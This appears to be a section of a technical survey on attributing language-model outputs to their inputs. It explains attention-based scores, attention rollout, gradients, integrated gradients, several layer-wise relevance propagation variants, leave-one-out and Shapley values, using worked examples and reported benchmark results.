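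Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention weights agree with two other measures of importance, gradients and leave-one-out. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention correlated at 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. When the task was to distinguish hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the low correlations are due to the LSTM's vectors, each of which may contain information from the whole text.

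Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on nearly all the datasets. They use this result to answer a possible objection, that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, which lowers any rank correlation. They argue that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out.

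In other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model and kept everything else fixed. In one, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was often small even when one word had originally received most of the attention. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For example, one negative review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model gave "waste" a high weight. The search found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave the same prediction. They concluded that a picture of the original weights can't show that the model made its prediction because of "waste".

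The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the correlations but objects to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce the alternatives. Their search also had a lot of freedom, because it could adjust a weight for every token (179 in an average IMDb review) while preserving only a single output number.

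Wiegreffe and Pinter first asked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained models that gave every word equal weight and compared their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) with those of models that learned attention weights. Equal weighting lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped the two news tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between these models, so the differences that Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

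Next they trained an entire adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of the adversary a and the original model b. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, KL measures how far one set of weights diverges from the other, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights different.

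Finally, they supplied the weights from each model to a much simpler network that sees every word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network. The F1 scores were:

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
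| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original weights work better than either equal weights or the weights the simple network learns itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights are much less useful than the original ones on every task except anaemia, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that the adversary's weights are not an equally good explanation.

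However, the IMDb adversary is also evidence against reading attention weights as an explanation. Its F1 score of 0.905 was as good as the original's 0.902, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. It predicted this well while favouring words that were of little use to the simple network, presumably because its vectors at those words contained information from the rest of the review. If so, a word can receive high attention even when the evidence came from other words.

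Such adversaries are easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that the training is too restrictive, because an adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to rely on the same patterns in the data.

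Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance in these LSTMs still stands, as does a weaker version of their second claim. On some tasks, different weights can accompany the same predictions, but they are harder to get from a trained model than from a search on each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this should give pause to anyone who wants one faithful explanation. They mainly defend attention as a source of plausible explanations. Neither paper tested a transformer, where attention mixes information across tokens again in every layer.

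### Following attention back through the layers

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), is meant to undo this mixing. It treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of an input token reaches a position in the top layer, it multiplies the shares along each path between the two and adds up the products.

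Rollout first averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer into a matrix W, with one row for each position that receives information. Skip connections also carry each position's own vector forward, so Abnar and Zuidema give them half the weight:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix. They then multiply the matrices of all L layers:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Take a model with two layers and three tokens. In the second layer, position 3 gives the three positions attention weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so token 2 looks by far the most important. The first layer has these weights:

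| Position in layer 1 | Attention weights | After adding the skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

With the skip connection, position 3's weights in the second layer become 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6. Its rollout score for token 1 is 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.25. The scores for tokens 2 and 3 are 0.27 and 0.48. Token 1 scores almost as high as token 2 despite its much smaller weight, because much of what position 2 contained had come from token 1.

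Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and correlated the effects on the prediction with the scores. In the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A variant called attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow. It reached 0.70 but takes much longer to compute. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was only slightly higher for rollout (0.13) than for raw attention (0.09).

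Abnar and Zuidema's models had no causal mask, and they warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that have one. In the example, position 1 can attend only to itself, so whatever share of attention reaches it stays there. If the model had ten layers, all with the first layer's weights, position 3's rollout scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.84, 0.05 and 0.11, although it gives tokens 1 and 2 equal attention in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Without a correction, an attention sink on the first token makes the problem worse, which may help to explain why rollout did much worse than random scores when Achtibat and colleagues tested it on Llama 2.

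Rollout also ignores value vectors and feed-forward blocks, and its scores don't depend on the target. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's vectors change. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds gradients and relevance propagation to make the scores specific to a target.

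### Checking the direction of the effect

Rollout scores and attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a word that made the output less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this is misleading. Their test takes the part of the input x* with the largest score w(x*), ignoring its sign, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its prediction:

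ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

A violation occurs when w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs. Suppose a model classifies a review as negative, and "good" has the highest attention weight. Removing "good" makes the model more confident that the review is negative, so ΔC is below zero while w(x*) is positive.

Liu and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on nine datasets, averaging over three ways of removing a token or image region. The shares of violations for raw attention and three combinations with its gradient were:

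| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

So in roughly three or four cases out of ten, the input with the most attention counted against the prediction. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention's lack of a sign. But multiplying attention by the gradient's size, which leaves every score positive, reduces violations slightly more than multiplying it by the gradient's sign. Part of the problem must therefore be that raw attention ranks the wrong token first. The text models tested were LSTMs and convolutional networks, so the exact rates may not carry over to current language models. The test also checks only the top token, so a method could pass it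 while getting all the others wrong.

### Learning which heads to trust

A common shortcut for modern language models is to average the attention weights over all layers and heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this with their surrogate method, ContextCite. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so testing it only on Llama would not have revealed the problem.

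Averaging counts the head that finds the field goals no more than the heads that attend to unrelated words. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learns one coefficient for each head. The score of source i is

τᵢ = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(i)

where aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. Suppose one head gives two sources weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.35 and 0.45, which puts the second source first. If the coefficients are 1 and 0.1, the scores are 0.61 and 0.18, and the first source wins.

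Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, they run 32 ablations that hide each source with probability one half, and record the probability p of the original sentence each time. They add up the scores of the sources that remain, as in the linear datamodeling score, and adjust the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and log(p/(1 − p)). The coefficients start out equal, so training begins from averaged attention.

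Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward runs of the model, but it is done only once per model. Scoring a new answer then requires no ablations and takes less than half as long as one forward run, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Fitting a separate surrogate model for each answer takes at least 32 forward runs to reach similar quality, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers.

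Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the reasoning of a 7B DeepSeek model. It consistently beat averaged attention and gradient size on the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did badly. On these measures, AT2 roughly matched surrogate models fitted with many ablations. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences.

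Like ContextCite, AT2 has an advantage on these measures because it learns to predict the effects of ablations. The comparison therefore shows that attention weights can predict those effects when combined with the right coefficients, not that the weights explain the output by themselves. The large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so there is no general rule about which layers to read.

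AT2 keeps some of attention's limitations. It adds up the sources' separate effects, so it misses interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. It also can't fully separate the reasons for predicting "cat" from the reasons for predicting "dog", because its inputs are attention weights.

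## What do gradients and relevance propagation show?

A gradient is specific to one target, such as "cat" or "dog", whereas attention weights are the same for every target. It shows how fast the target's logit would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. Developers train models with gradients, so all the main software libraries can compute them. One forward and one backward run through the model produce the gradients for every token, although the backward run takes extra memory.

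### Input-times-gradient

A slope measures sensitivity, not contribution. To get a contribution, input-times-gradient multiplies the slope by the input. If xᵢ is the vector of token i and f is the target's logit, the score is

score(i) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the dot product adds up the results for all the numbers in the vector. For the linear function f = 3a − 2b at a = 2 and b = 1, the slopes are 3 and −2. The scores are therefore 6 and −2, which add up to the output of 4.

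Gradient-based attribution can fail when the function is not linear. Researchers call one such failure saturation. Suppose f(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 2. The output is 1, and a small change to x leaves it at 1, so the gradient and input-times-gradient are both 0. But x is responsible for the whole output, because the output would be 0 if x were 0.

The final softmax of a language model saturates in the same way. The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the model is nearly certain of a token, explaining that token's probability would therefore give every input token a tiny score. Jantsch and colleagues give this as one reason for explaining logits instead of probabilities. They acknowledge that a logit leaves out suppression. A word in the prompt that makes "fries" more likely only by lowering the logits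 of "pizza" and "salad" gets no credit. Contrastive scores solve this for whichever rival token the user selects.

Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, because the slopes at two nearly identical inputs can differ considerably. In Arras and colleagues' test on singular and plural verbs, input-times-gradient placed the subject among its top two tokens in 26% of cases on GPT-2 small, compared with 28% for random scores. On Llama 3.2 1B, it did so in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for random scores. When Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on factual statements, the gap between recovery and disruption was 8.7 for input-times-gradient and 8.6 for random scores.

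### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For min(x, 1) with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

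Completeness means that the scores from the exact integral always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points (Achtibat and colleagues used 20), each of which requires its own gradient. If the approximate scores don't add up to the change in output, the user needs more points.

The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the score in the example is 0.5, and with a baseline of 1.5 it is 0, because the output is already 1 at that baseline. All of these scores are correct, but each measures the change from a different baseline.

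It is hard to choose a baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros, but neither that vector nor the points between it and the vector for "burgers" correspond to words, so the gradients at those points may reflect behaviour that no real prompt would produce. Other options are the vector of a padding token, if the model has one, or the average of all token vectors. Another word can also be the baseline, but with "salads" the scores explain why the prompt favours "fries" more than a prompt about salads would.

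Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their benchmark partly because a user normally has no known correct answer with which to choose a baseline, and earlier work on images found that the choice can greatly affect the quality of explanations. Repeating the calculation with a second baseline would at least show which scores depend on that choice.

Averaging the slopes helps. The table shows the gap between recovery and disruption that Jantsch and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 8B. A larger gap is better.

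| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input-times-gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |

Integrated gradients clearly beat input-times-gradient, but average attention weights did better still on all three tasks and require no gradients at all.

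### Weighting attention by its gradient

Gradients can also improve attention scores. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, multiplied attention weights by both gradients and relevance scores. In a second paper in 2021, the same researchers dropped the relevance scores, which according to Achtibat and colleagues made the results more faithful in layers that attend from one input to another. For the attention matrix A of each head, the simpler method computes

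Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. It then combines the layers as attention rollout does.

Suppose two heads give a token attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the gradients are −0.5 and 1. The products are −0.3 and 0.2. The negative product is replaced with zero, so the token's entry in Ā is (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. A second token has weights of 0.1 and 0.5 with gradients of 2 and 0.4. Both products are 0.2, so its entry is 0.2. The second token has the larger entry, although its average attention weight is lower (0.3 compared with 0.4).

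This fixes two problems with plain rollout. The scores now depend on the target and on the value vectors, since changing the attention to a token whose value vector is zero doesn't affect the logit. But the method discards the −0.3 in the example, so its scores still can't show that a token counted against the target.

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM, which is meant for language models with a causal mask, also combines attention maps with gradients of the target's logit. Its lead on Llama 3.1 8B came from a single dataset.

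### Dividing the output layer by layer

Relevance propagation starts from the value of the target's logit, not its slope. Bach and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2015 under the name layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The method assigns the logit to the last layer as its "relevance", divides it among the numbers that the layer received, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer should add up to the same total:

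Σ R(input tokens) = … = Σ R(last layer) = logit

Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear steps, which compute an output zⱼ by adding up inputs xᵢ multiplied by weights wⱼᵢ, sometimes with a constant, or bias, bⱼ. For these steps, the epsilon rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it added:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

If two inputs contributed 6 and −1 to an output of 5, and that output has a relevance of 10, the inputs receive relevances of 12 and −2. The small number ε, which has the same sign as zⱼ, keeps the divisor away from zero. Without it, inputs that contributed 6 and −5.99 would receive 600 and −599 times the output's relevance. Both ε and the bias absorb a little relevance, so conservation is not exact.

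In relevance propagation, a function with one input and one output passes all its relevance to that input. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, x therefore receives the full output of 1. Integrated gradients from 0 gives the same result but requires computing gradients at points between 0 and 2.

### Why attention needs rules of its own

The epsilon rule doesn't handle three operations in transformers well: matrix products of two computed quantities, the softmax, and normalisation. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed CP-LRP, a simple method that avoids most of the difficulty. It treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows back only through the value vectors. A token then gets credit for the information it supplied, but none for directing attention towards another token. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to send relevance through the queries and keys as well.

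In a matrix product, both factors depend on the input. When a head multiplies an attention weight of 0.5 by a value of 4, the result of 2 needs both numbers. If we applied the epsilon rule to each factor while treating the other as fixed, each would receive the whole relevance and the total would double. AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half. For attention weights A, values V and output O = AV, the relevance of the weight that position j gives to position i is

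R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

and the formula for V is the same except that it sums over j. Halving also has a justification from cost-sharing. If we switch on the two factors one at a time, starting from zero, the product appears only with the second one, so averaging over both orders gives each factor half.

The softmax is different because it has an output even when all its inputs are zero. With N tokens and equal attention scores, each token gets a weight of 1/N, which no particular score brought about. AttnLRP treats this part of the output like a bias, which may absorb relevance. For attention scores xᵢ and attention weights sᵢ, the rule is

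R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

which is simply input-times-gradient for this one step. Take attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, with weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose that only the first weight has any relevance, an amount of 1. The scores then receive 0.67, −0.24 and 0. The second is negative because raising that score would draw attention away from the first token. The three numbers add up to 0.42, and the rest of the relevance disappears into the bias.

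Giving up strict conservation at the softmax avoids a worse problem, numerical instability. Earlier versions of relevance propagation made the softmax pass on all of its relevance, either by spreading the bias evenly or by sending each weight's relevance straight to its own score. An attention score close to zero can then receive a lot of relevance, and the next step back divides by that score. Achtibat and colleagues compared the rules on a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. AttnLRP and CP-LRP produced relevances between −4 and 4, while both older rules produced values from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ that looked like random noise.

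Normalisation layers rescale each vector to a standard size. Doubling the input hardly changes the output, so input-times-gradient would assign almost no relevance to the input as a whole. Under typical settings, the bias would receive more than 99% of the relevance. AttnLRP follows Ali and colleagues in treating the number the layer divides by as a constant and passing relevance through unchanged.

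Despite its many rules, AttnLRP can run as a modified version of input-times-gradient. Arras and colleagues proved that this only requires changing how a few operations pass back their gradients. In a multiplication, for example, the software leaves the result unchanged but halves the gradient to each factor. Multiplying the final gradients by the inputs then gives exactly the AttnLRP scores, 1.5 to 2 times as fast as with the original software.

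Relevance propagation also scores the model's internal parts, and researchers can test these scores by changing those parts and seeing how the output changes. With the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023, predicts "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to sentences about cold and was highly relevant to this prediction. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This is good evidence that the neurons influence the output, but a few selected examples can't show how often the scores are right.

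### Where relevance propagation and leave-one-out disagree

Relevance propagation takes a fraction of the compute of leave-one-out, and in a purely linear model the two give identical scores. In transformers the scores differ. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to two of AttnLRP's rules, the ones for products and for the softmax.

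One objection to the product rule is that it violates implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan et al. that requires two networks to have the same attributions if they always give the same output for the same input. You et al. use the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The rule splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. If a computer multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12, and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 instead. The table adds the scores from the two gradient methods.

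| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (set to 0) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Input-times-gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Halving rule, 2 × 3 first | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving rule, 3 × 4 first | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

You and colleagues tested whether this matters in a trained network by building two small attention models that recognise handwritten digits. The models had the same weights and no softmax, so they could multiply queries, keys and values in different orders and still give the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two models had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for both. Even so, integrated gradients agreed with leave-one-out less than AttnLRP did. Its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with those from leave-one-out,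 compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two models.

How serious this is depends on what an explanation is for. If a faithful explanation has to reflect how the model reached its output, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, then two networks that take different steps might deserve different explanations. But it is hard to see why a number should get twice the credit just because the computer multiplied by it last. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping, and You and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct test. Their example shows a flaw in the rule, but not that the rule distorts the scores for any current language model.

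The second objection is that the softmax rule uses the slope at a single point. When the attention scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal and the slopes hardly distinguish between tokens, although removing one token entirely might change a lot. To isolate this effect, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, on BERT-base models trained to classify single sentences from film reviews (SST) or whole reviews (IMDB). The area columns give the area between the two deletion curves, where higher is better.

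| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Area, SST | Area, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubles the correlation on SST but makes almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because the words in longer texts are more closely related to each other. They also conclude that the softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers. The SST results fit this conclusion, since skipping the softmax in only the top six of BERT's twelve layers raises the correlation to 0.55, while skipping it in the bottom six raises it to just 0.29. On IMDB, however, skipping it in the top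 two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, comes from skipping it in the lowest seven to nine.

Agreement with leave-one-out may not be the right goal. The area columns show that both versions of relevance propagation beat leave-one-out itself on the deletion curves, by a factor of two on IMDB. Part of the reason may be that the IMDB curves delete blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out scored tokens one at a time and so would miss evidence that appears more than once in a review. A method that matched leave-one-out perfectly would have the same weakness.

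Other tests don't clearly favour CP-LRP either. When Arras and colleagues used the methods to find a verb's subject, AttnLRP scored higher than CP-LRP on BERT-base (0.78 to 0.69) and Llama 3.2 1B (0.88 to 0.69), but lower on GPT-2 small (0.71 to 0.74). CP-LRP can therefore be closer to leave-one-out on BERT and still be worse at finding the subject. Achtibat and colleagues also found AttnLRP more faithful than CP-LRP in their own deletion tests on Llama 2 7B.

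As a possible remedy, You and colleagues propose treating a larger part of the attention block as a single step. Relevance would then pass through the queries, keys, softmax and values together, without separate rules whose errors can build up. Researchers have done something similar in image classifiers by merging a normalisation step with the layer before it. You and colleagues don't work out the rule or test it in the paper.

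### Later versions of relevance propagation

Newer methods mostly fix other problems. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so transformers need information about each token's position. Some models add a position vector to the token's vector, while others, including Llama, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP assigned no relevance to this information. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token paired with its position. When the model adds position vectors, PA-LRP splits relevance in proportion to what the token and its position contribute. If a number in the first layer is the sum of 3 from the token and 1 from its position, and has a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. When the model rotates queries and keys, the rotation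 receives half of their relevance in every layer. The method then adds up the positive relevance of the token and its positions to get one score per token.

Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on three Llama 2 models trained on film reviews, on Llama 3 8B and on DeiT, an image classifier. Its advantage over AttnLRP on the language models is usually small. On a measure of how well the model's output is preserved when only the top tokens are present, PA-LRP scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779 on Llama 2 7B. For next-word prediction on Llama 3 8B, they scored 0.562 and 0.559. A position-only version of PA-LRP scored 0.771 on Llama 2 7B, almost as much as AttnLRP. The paper also reports that the full method cut one error measure by 51% on the smallest Llama model, but the position-only version achieved that reduction, while the full method cut the error by 39%.

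Existing relevance propagation software defines its rules for whole layers, so each new model design needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which defines rules for the 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, from which programmers build all these layers. The main difficulty is that software libraries store only what they need for gradients. The gradient of a sum doesn't depend on the numbers added, so the library discards them, but relevance propagation needs them to calculate each number's share of the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones this calculation, continues back through the network until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing numbers, and then fills in the shares.

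DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. The software can therefore process these models, but this doesn't show that its scores are faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four models, all older designs. On the image classifier ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP equalled AttnLRP, and on VGG16 it slightly beat an established LRP program. On the language models, the top-scoring token was inside the model's own answer in 97% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 99% for Flan-T5-large. This test was fairly easy because the answers were phrases in the text, and Lee and Millan Arias didn't run any rival methods on it.

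Layer-wise Target Propagation, a 2026 method by Jantsch and colleagues, is meant to score attention heads and neurons as efficiently as tokens. It sends a vector backward instead of an amount of relevance, starting with the vector that the model multiplies with its final vector to get the target's logit. At each layer, it computes the vector that would play the same role one layer earlier. A token's score is the dot product of its own vector and the vector that reaches its position. On reading comprehension with Llama 3.1 8B, computing the attributions took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching, which alters one part at a time and reruns the model.

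Jantsch and colleagues tested the method on six models, including Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 32B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between recovery and disruption was 28.1 for factual statements (compared with 19.6 for the best other method), 74.8 for reading comprehension (compared with 72.4) and 30.2 for film reviews (compared with 11.9). The improvement was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

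However, the comparison did not include AttnLRP, which is similar to Layer-wise Target Propagation. Both use the same softmax rule, which Layer-wise Target Propagation took from AttnLRP. Layer-wise Target Propagation also gives half the weight to values and a quarter each to queries and keys, as AttnLRP's halving rule does when applied to both matrix products in attention. The two methods may therefore give very similar scores, and only a direct comparison could show how much of the improvement is new. Both also lose relevance in the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues measured how far the token scores were from adding up to the logit, on a scale where 0 means exact conservation. Their method scored 0.73, better than input-times-gradient's 1.01 but still far from exact conservation.

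## What can be learned by removing parts of the prompt?

Ablation methods remove part of the prompt and measure what changes, although the shortened prompts may read unnaturally. Gradients and relevance propagation instead estimate a token's influence from the model's internal computations.

Leave-one-out is the simplest of these methods. For a response R and a source i, the score is

score(i) = log p(R | whole prompt) − log p(R | prompt without source i)

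The software supplies the original response instead of having the model write a new one, and records the probability that the model gives to each token in that response. The examples with sources A and B below use plain differences between probabilities, which are easier to follow for short answers.

Every source requires its own run, so long documents need many runs. In TyDi QA, one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test ContextCite, the context is a whole Wikipedia article, with 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

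### When two sources contain the same evidence

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains source A, source B or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. If the prompt contains both, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.9. Leave-one-out therefore gives both sources a score of 0, although removing both would lower the probability to 0.1.

Now suppose the model needs both sources, so that the probability is 0.9 with A and B together and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either source lowers the probability by 0.8, so each gets a score of 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the change from removing both. *TracLLM* gives an example where a model must combine two texts to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

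Repetition causes the same problem when researchers divide credit among cooperating AI agents. In one case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agent roles had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. The model's memory can also act as a second copy, as in the tests by Trinh and colleagues, and editing the prompt cannot remove that copy.

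### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing the gains of cooperation, does give credit for repeated evidence. It starts from an empty context, adds the sources one at a time, records how much each one changes the result when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If v(S) is the result with only the sources in the set S, source i gets

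φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of sources and the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

With two sources there are only two orders. If either source suffices, A raises the probability by 0.8 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second. If the model needs both, these two numbers are swapped. A's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so it is 0.4 in both cases. The table adds two more cases.

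| Relationship | Neither | One source | Both | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Both needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Separate effects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| No effect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Shapley values can be the same whether either of two sources suffices, the model needs both, or each contributes independently. Leave-one-out scores differ across these three cases, but they are the same for two sources that each suffice as for two that have no effect. Two sources produce four probabilities (with neither, only A, only B, and both), and one score per source can't preserve all of them. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know which case applies, since deleting one source is harmless if either suffices but harmful if the model needs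 both.

A third number that would help is the interaction between A and B, v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither). It is −0.8 if either is sufficient, 0.8 if both are necessary, and 0 in the other two cases. But 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs, and groups of three or more can also interact.

Shapley values have three attractive properties: they add up to the difference between the results for the full context and the empty one, they give equal scores to sources that play identical roles, and they give 0 to a source that never changes the result. They are the only scores that have these properties and are also additive, meaning the scores for the sum of two results are the sums of the separate scores.

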